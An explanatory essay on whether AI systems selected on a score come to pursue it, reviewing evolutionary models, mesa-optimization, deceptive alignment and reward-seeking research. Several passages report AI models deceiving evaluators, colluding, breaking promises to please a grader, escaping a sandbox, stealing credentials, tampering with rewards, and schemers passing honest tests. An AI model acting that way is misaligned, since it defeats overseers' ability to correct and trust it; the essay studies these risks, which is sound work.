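*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AI evolution as a branching tree in which each program designs its successors and no program appears twice, because random mutation describes such systems poorly. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its successors.

In this model, a program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first lineage has grown threefold and the second 1,024-fold. Average fitness may not rise, since programs might keep designing worse successors. But it converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a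 "locked" copy, roughly a line of descendants just like itself.

That result guarantees a high score but does not guarantee that the intended goal is preserved. If usefulness to people is correlated with fitness, and there is a limit to how harmful a program can be, usefulness settles at the level that goes with maximum fitness. Without that limit, a tiny share of extremely harmful programs can outweigh all the rest. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection produces both ability and deception. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs cannot adapt their designs to what people or other AIs do.

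Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, calculates how far a population's average goal will end up from the designers' target. The designers keep pulling every agent's goal towards the target, while selection gives more resources to agents whose goals bring in more reward. The average settles where the two forces balance:

distance from target = dispersion × reward pull / control strength

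Dispersion is the variance of the agents' goals, and reward pull is how much faster an agent grows for each unit its goal moves in the rewarded direction. Suppose the dispersion is 4 and the reward pull is 0.1. Selection then moves the average goal by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 per unit of time (the covariance term of the Price equation). If control closes 20% of the gap between the average goal and the target per unit of time, the average settles 2 units from the target, because 20% of 2 is 0.4. Doubling the control halves this distance, but it reaches zero only if the environment stops rewarding departures from the target or all the agents have the same goal.

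The formula assumes that growth varies linearly with the goal and that dispersion stays constant. Qian tested it on populations of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with the criteria fixed in advance, and the second assumption failed. In all 72 runs, the agents clustered around shared goals and their dispersion fell below the minimum needed for the test. When reward or control changed, a population switched from one goal to another abruptly rather than gradually. The formula had not fitted smaller models either, so Qian now presents it only as mathematics. The failure suggests that a population of language-model agents may agree closely on the wrong goal.

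### Learning a rule and losing it again

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices for all copies, and only the copies that made that choice leave offspring.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of a reward, but a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, after five generations on average. In the lineage that grows fastest, 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. If each rewarded copy leaves two offspring, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, compared with 16% for a 90–10 split. Selection therefore preserves the rule in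 proportion to how often the environment rewards it.

This depends on all the copies facing the same situation together. If each copy's reward were independent of the others', the lineage that always chose the task would grow fastest. The model also assumes that the odds stay constant whatever the copies do, and that the lineage is large enough for luck to average out.

Brennan and colleagues then ask what happens to an agent that has learned a rule from people and moves to a test environment that rewards only the task. Suppose people rewarded the rule h times and never the task, and the test environment has since rewarded the task n times. In the version with no initial preference, the share of copies that break the rule is

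(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

If h is 100, half the copies break the rule after 100 task rewards. But an evaluator who checks one random copy after each reward will probably have caught a violation after only 12, when about one copy in nine breaks the rule. Raising h to 1,000 increases the first figure to 1,000 but the second only to 37. Long training therefore protects the agent's usual behaviour much better than it prevents the first violation.

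Forgetting removes most of this protection. If each new reward moves an agent's behaviour 10% of the way towards the rewarded choice, seven task rewards are enough to make most copies break the rule, however long they had followed it. Brennan and colleagues tested these ideas on small neural networks and found that memory mattered there too, but they do not claim that language models work the same way.

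### Agents that learn from their own history

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience can undo trained behaviour. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to use a coding tool on maths problems where the tool helped. The model then went through five rounds of easy problems, with its past choices and rewards added to its prompt. After each round, they tested it on hard problems.

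The agent earned 1.2 points for a correct answer to an easy problem. It lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. On easy problems it could solve either way, skipping the tool therefore doubled its net score from 0.5 to 1.0. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points, so there the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

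The results on the hard problems were as follows:

| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for tool use | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both trained models started out more accurate than the untrained one but ended slightly less accurate. The GRPO model's tool use fell in every round, and fastest in the first, which looks more like a gradual decline than the sudden tipping in the paper's title.

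In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and collusion was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. When four colluders were needed, training against collusion had cut the initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion rose again when the reward required only two or four colluders, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. Collusion thus rose and fell with its rewards, much as a trait's frequency does under selection.

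These experiments involved no selection among copies. Only the model's prompt changed, not its weights, so clearing the history should restore the original behaviour. The experiments are good evidence that rewarded experience can override training, but weaker evidence about inherited goals. Using a calculation tool is also very different from following a safety rule.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied safety more directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They found that some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. Even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these problems.

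### Did the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits follow their goals?

If a language model writes the edits, designers might hope to keep a lineage to its intended goal by giving the model a specific goal for each edit. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether edits follow such directions. For most edits, the system had picked one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random, and a language model had examined that failure and proposed an improvement. If the failure guided the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

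The edits showed no clear advantage on the chosen tasks. Across 145 edits, 12 new agents solved the chosen task, compared with about 16.4 expected by chance. The success rate was 8.3% on the chosen tasks and 11.6% on the others, a difference that could easily be luck. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more. However, the instructions asked for general improvements, not a fix for the chosen task, and this comparison would not detect an edit that helped equally with every failure.

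The designers had also written some goals themselves, such as avoiding empty answers or staying within the model's limit on text length. Every new agent that had either goal and worked well enough for full testing improved on the intended measure. But only 18% of attempts with the text-length goal produced an agent that worked that well, compared with 40% of other edits. Across all attempts, these two goals raised the success rate by 10 and 3 percentage points, and neither increase was clearly different from chance.

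The system's benchmark score still rose, although a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In He's simulation of edits that neither helped nor harmed on average, selection alone produced a best score of 51% in the median run, close to the real system's 50%. The real run without an archive, and so without selection by score, reached a best score of 23.3% in 80 iterations. Selection could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement, although the simulation does not rule out other explanations.

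This weakens the third reply to Yudkowsky, at least for agents like these, because an agent that edits its own code can preserve a goal only if its edits reliably do what it intends. The reanalysis also found no sign that better agents made better edits, although agents that edited themselves produced working successors more often than the fixed starting agent did. Relevant feedback can make edits more reliable. In one of He's own experiments, it raised a small model's success at fixing a chosen failure by 20 percentage points, but the gain for a second model was not statistically significant.

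### Is the loss of safety inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents cannot have all three of the following properties:

- *continuous self-evolution*, in which the agents keep learning from their own interactions
- *complete isolation*, in which they receive no new information about human standards of safety
- *safety invariance*, in which they remain as safe as they were at the start

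The proof compares the agents' outputs with an ideal distribution of safe outputs. In each round, the agents train on a limited sample of their own outputs, so rare outputs can be missing. For example, if each output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a suitable response to an unusual emergency, a sample of 5,000 outputs will contain no such response 61% of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that a response tends to become less likely when neither it nor anything similar appears in the sample. Over many rounds, the agents drift away from the ideal distribution.

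The proof relies heavily on that assumption. It also uses a standard theorem, which shows that isolated agents cannot gain information about human standards but not that they must lose it. A system that copied itself exactly would lose none. The measure also counts some harmless changes as a loss of safety, since agents that gave only a few bland but safe answers would also move away from the ideal.

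Isolation is also a strict condition. If people score the agents on safety in every generation, they keep supplying new information about human standards, and the result no longer applies. The trilemma is therefore compatible with the first reply to Yudkowsky. A fixed score can be an anchor, but only if it measures safety.

The main real-world examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one conversation, agents adopted an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and in another they added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. Wang and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how common such behaviour was or whether it increased. The researchers also report declining safety in two small closed systems, which is closer to a test of the theory.

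Chen, Feng and colleagues are more cautious in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026), a survey drawing on 683 papers. They conclude that the evidence does not establish how often self-evolving agents drift when nobody is attacking them, and they treat the trilemma as a constraint on design, not a forecast. They do describe how drift could happen without an attacker, when an agent keeps a change that worked in one setting and reuses it where the original safety assumptions no longer hold. They also cite evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe.

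Few researchers have tested whether intended goals survive over long periods. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, finds no standard way to test systems that change continuously, and finds that existing systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of safety-critical abilities. Short experiments can detect losses that the rewards encourage, like the fall in tool use that Han and colleagues measured, but they would probably miss slower losses. For example, if 1% of copies lost a habit in each generation and the score did not depend on it, about 95% would still have it after five generations.

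## Does a system selected on a score come to pursue that score?

Selection on a score can produce a system that pursues the score, but it doesn't have to, and the scores alone can't show whether it has.

Suppose four coding agents pass exactly the same tests. The first pursues working software, which is the designers' aim. The second pursues a high score and writes working software because that currently scores well. The third pursues passing tests, which usually goes along with a high score. The fourth pursues nothing and follows fixed steps that happen to suit these tasks. Their scores are equal, so on average they leave equal numbers of copies. In terms of the Price equation, the goal does not covary with the score, so selection does not change the mix of goals. Luck and the source of new candidates then determine which goal becomes common.

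The difference between the two agents appears when the scoring changes. If the company replaces the tests with a reviewer who likes long comments, the score-seeking agent will start padding its comments, while the agent that pursues working software will have no reason to.

### When a search produces another search

A program can score well without pursuing anything, as GenProg's "sorting" program did by returning an empty list. Hubinger and colleagues investigated when training will instead produce a program that itself searches through possible plans, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*.

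Their main argument concerns where the searching is cheaper. Training can work out good responses in advance and store them as habits, or it can build a program that works out a response when it meets a new situation. The paper measures this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Building a program that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

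(P − f(x))/N + x

The x is not divided by N because the program can direct its whole search at the situation it is in.

For example, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of internal search take 20 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, habits provide 100 bits per situation, while putting all of P into internal search provides 50. With 100 kinds, habits provide 10 bits and internal search still provides 50. Internal search is better above 20 kinds of situation. The paper presents this as a toy model, since real situations share a lot and the number of bits needed to build a search may vary between environments.

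A preference for short programs also favours internal search, because a general maze solver can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty on running time disfavours internal search. A method that improves candidates in small steps may never reach a complete search algorithm, because half of one may not raise the score at all. This is probably less of an obstacle when a language model writes the mutations, because it can write a whole search routine in one edit.

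Even if training finds such a program, its objective can be anything that did well on the training tasks, such as reaching red things in the maze with red doors. The most worrying case in the paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with some other objective learns what the training process rewards and does it as a means to its own end, so its scores could be excellent. This was theory in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems than existed then.

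### Turner's argument against reward-seeking

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that even if a trained system pursues something, reward is not the obvious candidate. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

In the reinforcement learning methods he considers, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that lead to the reward are about rubbish, so training strengthens those. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. A robot that pursues clean floors might even avoid pressing the button, since it could predict that pressing it would change what it pursues.

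Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every goal is red, for example, it selects equally for reaching something red.

This is right only if the reward always matches the task. If some tests are wrong, or an exploit exists, the two differ during training, and an agent that pursues the reward can earn more of it than one that pursues the task. The robot example also starts with a system that has no concept of reward. A language model has already learned about graders and tests from its training text, so it may already contain reward-related computations that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed what starting from a language model would change.

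### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from a principle that both sides of this dispute can accept: a motivation gains influence if it causes behaviour that gets it selected. By a motivation for X, they mean a part of the system that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. One system can have several. Their method has four steps:

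1. Choose a possible motivation, such as a desire for tests to pass.
2. Work out what a system with that motivation would do in training.
3. Trace the consequences of those actions, to see how far they increase the motivation's influence on the finished system. In the simplest version, this happens only through reward.
4. Allow for how likely the motivation was to arise in the first place.

The second step matters because whether training strengthens a motivation depends on what the system can do. Suppose a system is motivated to get a high number in its reward log. If it can't edit the log, it has to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, it may do that instead, and then training doesn't strengthen the motivation.

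Three kinds of motivation can earn the highest reward in training. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. *Schemers* want something that being selected will help them get later, such as long-term power. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing a reviewer, that together earn just as much reward. Systems of all three kinds can behave identically in training. Whenever the reward is flawed, a system with the motivation its designers intended earns less than these, because it doesn't exploit the flaws.

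A population of agents shows how the third and fourth steps combine. Suppose language models produce 20 agents that pursue the aim for every one that pursues the score. If a few faulty tests give the score-seekers 5% more offspring, the two types become equally common after about 61 generations, and after 100 there are more than six score-seekers for every agent that pursues the aim. With perfect tests, the ratio stays at 20 to 1 apart from drift. In a short run, selection may therefore not overcome the initial ratio.

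Mallen and Shlegeris list several influences on those odds. One general goal may take fewer weights to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are also far more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than ways of wanting reward. A commenter objected that such counts mean little without knowing which goals neural networks tend to learn. Pressure for speed favours kludges, because habits take less reasoning than working back from a distant goal. Training on human text could favour the intended motivation if that text describes it clearly. These influences favour different outcomes, so the model is more useful for explaining why each outcome is possible than for predicting which will occur.

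Testing a system before release adds another round of selection. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", developers credibly offer the system a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency. A schemer refuses because it wants to be deployed, so the test can remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. The follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* identifies a larger gap in the behavioral selection model, which leaves out how a system's motivations may change when it reflects on them.

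### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. In the best-known example, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent scored 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the score matched the intended goal. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

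Counting coins can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so the system may not have had a single goal.

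Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

These experiments show that an agent rewarded for one thing can learn to pursue another competently. They don't establish whether the agent searched through plans internally, and Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

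### Language models that follow the grader

The CoinRun agent pursued something that correlated with reward, much as Turner would expect. Language models can also learn about the *grader*, the evaluator that scores their answers. A model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour a grader's preferences over their developers' by changing what the models believed about both. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that rewards one thing and developers who prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader's preference,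 the model is favouring the grader. The documents described both preferences because a model told only the grader's might reasonably infer that the developers wanted the same thing.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that targeted its abilities and included no safety training. The models broke their promises at these rates:

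| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so nearly all the change came from the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's preference in a second test, about falsifying reports.

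The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3, the tendency to favour the grader over users, developers or an invented EU law generally rose during training. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, some of which showed little or no rise.

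Following the grader is a looser condition than Turner's, because a model that breaks its promise still completes the task and so doesn't have to choose between the task and the reward. In one transcript that comes closer to Turner's condition, a user asked for an odd number, stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 deliberately ignored the user's request. But Højmark and colleagues selected that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

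They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where editing the tests earned a reward. In the coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the other, Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning that exploit seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. The large difference between the two models suggests that the starting model matters a great deal.

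Anthropic deliberately trained a large model, "Hacker-Opus", with reinforcement learning on many of its real training environments that contained exploits. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in simulated tests the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. One would expect a system that pursues its score across new situations to steal an answer key, and tampering with the reward is close to what Turner thought unlikely. But the model also gave advice on building biological weapons when a researcher asked. That is harder to explain as an attempt to score well, so training on exploits seems to have changed more than one goal.

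*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier Anthropic study, describes a model that learned to exploit the way it was scored and also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. When the training prompts presented the exploits as acceptable, the model could still learn them, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewarded behaviour alone therefore did not determine what else the model learned.

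It is also unclear whether models that follow the grader want its approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first more likely for current models. Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both cases.

### What carries over to selection

These experiments used gradient training, so their percentages don't predict how often evolved agents will pursue the score they are selected on. Some of the arguments carry over, though. Several goals can produce the same scores whatever the training method, and Hubinger and colleagues include genetic algorithms among the step-by-step searches they consider. The behavioural selection model also applies if a motivation gains influence through offspring instead of reward.

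Turner's account of the rubbish robot applies less well to selection. Reinforcement learning adjusts the computations that led to a reward, whereas selection copies the whole candidate. A goal that contributed nothing to the score can therefore spread because it happens to be in the same candidate as a good editing tool. Turner's point about correlates still holds, since selection also favours whatever reliably accompanies a high score.

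The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems evolve only the harness around a fixed model, so the model keeps the tendencies it learned in earlier training. If it already tries to satisfy graders, every candidate may do so, and selection on the harness would have little variation in that tendency to act on. But a mutation could add an instruction to find out how the evaluator scores answers, and later agents would inherit it if it raised their scores. Designers could at least read that instruction, which is easier than finding a goal in a model's weights.

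Evolved agents could also pursue being copied rather than scoring high. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take similar motivations seriously. The two goals would usually favour the same actions, since agents that score high get copied.

### Observations that would tell the goals apart

To tell these goals apart, designers have to create situations in which they favour different actions. For the coding agents, three changes would be informative:

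| What the agent pursues | The evaluator starts to reward short code that fails for some users | The usual command for running tests stops working | A harmful act would earn a top score, but the designers would then discard the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software | Keeps writing working code | Finds another way to check the code | Refuses |
| A high score | Writes short, faulty code | Looks for what the evaluator now rewards | Accepts |
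| Passing tests | Keeps making the old tests pass | Finds another way to run the tests | Ignores the offer unless it helps tests pass |
| Being copied | Writes short, faulty code | Looks for what will get it copied | Refuses |
| Nothing | Repeats its usual steps | Probably gets stuck | Depends on its habits |

No single column distinguishes all five. For example, an agent that aims for working software and one that aims to be copied both refuse the harmful offer, but they respond differently when the evaluator starts rewarding faulty code.

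The agent also has to believe the situation is real. When Højmark and colleagues described a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the description as a test and did what they thought the testers wanted. GPT-5.5 submitted code in the users' preferred style for this reason. Training models on invented documents was meant to avoid this problem, but the researchers doubt it will keep working if future models can recognise implanted beliefs.

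Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence than a mention of the grader in the model's written reasoning, because the intervention shows that the representation affected what the model did. It doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval or used information about the grader for some other purpose.

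Researchers can also practise on models whose goals they already know. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, their method correctly identified whom each version favoured. On the other three sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but a failed measurement would produce much the same result.

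## What does biological evolution show about the goals of evolved minds?

Biological evolution selects for reproductive success, which corresponds to the score in selection-based AI training. This selection produced the human mind, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Writers on AI safety have long used this as evidence that an AI may not pursue what its developers train it on. Evolution has no designer and therefore no aim, so the comparison is relevant only to whether a selected system pursues its score, not to whether the score was a good one.

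### Inclusive genetic fitness

An organism's *fitness* is, at its simplest, the number of offspring it leaves. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton extended the idea to relatives, who share many of the same genes. An animal's *inclusive fitness* counts the offspring it produces by its own efforts, plus the extra offspring it helps relatives produce, multiplied by its relatedness to those relatives. Relatedness is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins.

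Suppose a gene makes a bird raise one chick fewer so that its sister can raise three more. The bird loses 1 and gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the gene will tend to spread. If the bird helped a cousin instead, it would gain only 3 × 1/8 = 0.375, and the gene would tend to disappear.

Writers on AI usually say *inclusive genetic fitness*, which isn't a standard term in biology. They use it loosely to mean either an individual's inclusive fitness or a gene's success at becoming more common.

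### The argument from human evolution

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced humans, who can understand fitness but pursue other things. The usual example is that people enjoy sex and use contraception.
3. Strong selection on one criterion can therefore produce a mind that pursues something else.
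4. AI training is similar enough to natural selection that the same thing may happen there.

Yudkowsky used the argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to go badly, and called humans the only known case. Nate Soares, who works with him, added a claim about timing. He wrote that apes ate and mated by instinct because they could not reason about fitness. When their descendants became able to, they still did not choose meals and partners by calculating fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares expects a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, when a system's abilities suddenly carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes the passage about apes and then disputes it.

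Yudkowsky and Soares made the analogy central to a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they use the chapter to argue against the intuition that repeatedly selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will produce friendly AIs.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of squirrels: those that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so selection produced squirrels with an urge to hide nuts. To hide nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, a squirrel would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters without a brain capable of that. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored visible leaks that made no sound. The human taste for sugar probably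 has a similar origin. Sweetness used to be a good sign of nutrition, and genes could link it to pleasure far more easily than they could encode knowledge of nutrition.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also favours whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour in training, and suggest that language models have acquired an urge to flatter users in this way. But flattery is a poor analogy for the sweet tooth. By their own account, training often rewarded models for flattering people, so the reward itself may have been flawed. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a closer analogy, because its habit scored well in training and stopped working in a new setting.

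### Was fitness what selection selected for?

Kaj Sotala, who has written a critique of the argument, thinks its opening step is wrong because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection selects for. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets all of them breed, but only some of the darker ones, so that each copy of the pale gene leaves 45 copies and each copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. These fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured paleness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading, arguing that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all four definitions it compares, including inclusive fitness.

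In nature, the favoured traits also keep changing. English peppered moth populations became darker when soot blackened the cities and paler when the air cleared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. The first shrubs to grow trunks gain by shading their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all grow wood with energy they could have used for fruit.

Sotala concludes that selection gave people many separate desires, including for sex, children and friendship, and that people still pursue them. An AI always trained on the same criterion should then be more likely to pursue it than humans were to pursue fitness.

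Leo Gao, who led the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation, replied that the breeder differs from the birds that eat moths. A breeder can pick a colour on a whim, and that choice determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths survive, and this determines the colour. All the changes in colour have survival and reproduction in common, so it is reasonable to treat them as the criterion.

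Gao also doubted that a changing environment makes evolution special, since a program that learns Go by playing copies of itself faces one too. A trick may win only until the program's opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answered that the program is still rewarded for winning, whereas bacteria can benefit from making a toxin at one time and from not making it at another. But a toxin is a means of leaving descendants, just as a trick is a means of winning, so the parallel seems to hold.

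The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Sotala accepts that a desire can persist while its consequences change, so an AI that does what its developers want in one setting may not do so in another. He rejects the claim that human history gives strong reason to expect the AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. Gao thinks the point Sotala accepts is worrying enough, because a mind with abstract motives has to work out its own actions. Fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala answers that people thousands of years ago would have understood that goal and cheered.

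The argument holds despite this objection if it starts from the more careful premise that selection favoured traits to the extent that they raised fitness in the environments of the time. That premise doesn't imply that selection ever favoured a desire for fitness itself.

### Do people pursue something other than fitness?

Contraception is a weaker example than it looks. People limited their families long before modern methods existed, often by infanticide. Sotala cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In harsh conditions, this may have increased the number of children who survived. Because babies need years of care, a desire for sex alone could never have been enough to raise surviving children, and most people also want children. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them. *The curious case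 of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that some couples use IVF to have children without the pleasure of sex.

A commenter on that essay offers a better example, sperm donation. A donor can father hundreds of children with little effort, while most men have one or two. The largest known genetic advantage in recent human evolution, the ability to digest milk as an adult, was about 5%, while men who don't donate are passing up gains of more than 10,000%. Not every man could gain that much, because there would be too few recipients. Still, if men pursued fitness, clinics would have long queues of donors, but the commenter notes that Britain has a shortage.

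Since the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have similarly argued that animals don't calculate fitness but act on hunger, fear, attraction and other adaptations that helped their ancestors. Feedback about fitness arrives far too slowly to learn from, since an animal that judged its choices by its number of grandchildren would probably die before it had any results to learn from.

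Cannell argues that humans are a great success by evolutionary standards. The human population is more than 10,000 times what one would expect for a typical great ape. If intelligence usually broke the link between behaviour and reproduction, there might be ruins left by intelligent species that lost interest in reproducing, but nobody has found any.

A commenter objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene that gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours will take over even if everyone has half as many offspring once the whole population carries it. A large human population is therefore weak evidence that people are good at spreading their own genes.

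Soares answers that people, however numerous, regularly trade fitness for other values. He asks whether a reader would give up the enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanical sense that served the same function slightly better. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once. Few parents would stop loving a child who somehow no longer had a genome.

Cannell and Soares can both be right, because Cannell counts people and Soares describes what people want. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes human reproduction as well above chance but well below the optimum, and treats the choice between "aligned" and "misaligned" as a matter of interpretation.

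For AI, it matters more whether the old desires keep producing a high score as abilities grow. Birth rates in many rich countries are now too low to maintain their populations. Cannell expects selection to correct this, because people who consciously want many descendants will leave more of them. If those people had three children per couple, everyone else had 1.5, and children always took after their parents, the first group would grow from 1% of the population to half in about seven generations, or roughly two centuries. That is quick for evolution, but a powerful AI could do great damage in that time. Cannell accepts that the comparison fails if one AI suddenly takes over the world.

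### Which part of evolution corresponds to training?

Natural selection changes which genes are common, but it doesn't directly adjust anyone's thoughts. Genes build a brain that finds some things rewarding, such as sweetness and company, and the brain then learns from those rewards and from everything else that happens to it. Selection, innate rewards and learning within a lifetime all contribute to a person's fondness for a particular bakery, but only the learning involves that specific bakery.

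Critics of the analogy therefore dispute which level to compare with AI training. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers to treat the genome as the counterpart of computer code:

| In humans | If evolution corresponds to training | If lifetime learning corresponds to training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers writing the training code |
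| Genome | What training adjusts | The training code, including the reward function |
| Learning within a lifetime | Learning after training | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model in use | The trained model in use |

The genome is also too small to contain an adult's values in any detail. It has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 86 trillion connections between neurons, or about 14,000 for every bit in the genome. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust every connection in an artificial network directly.

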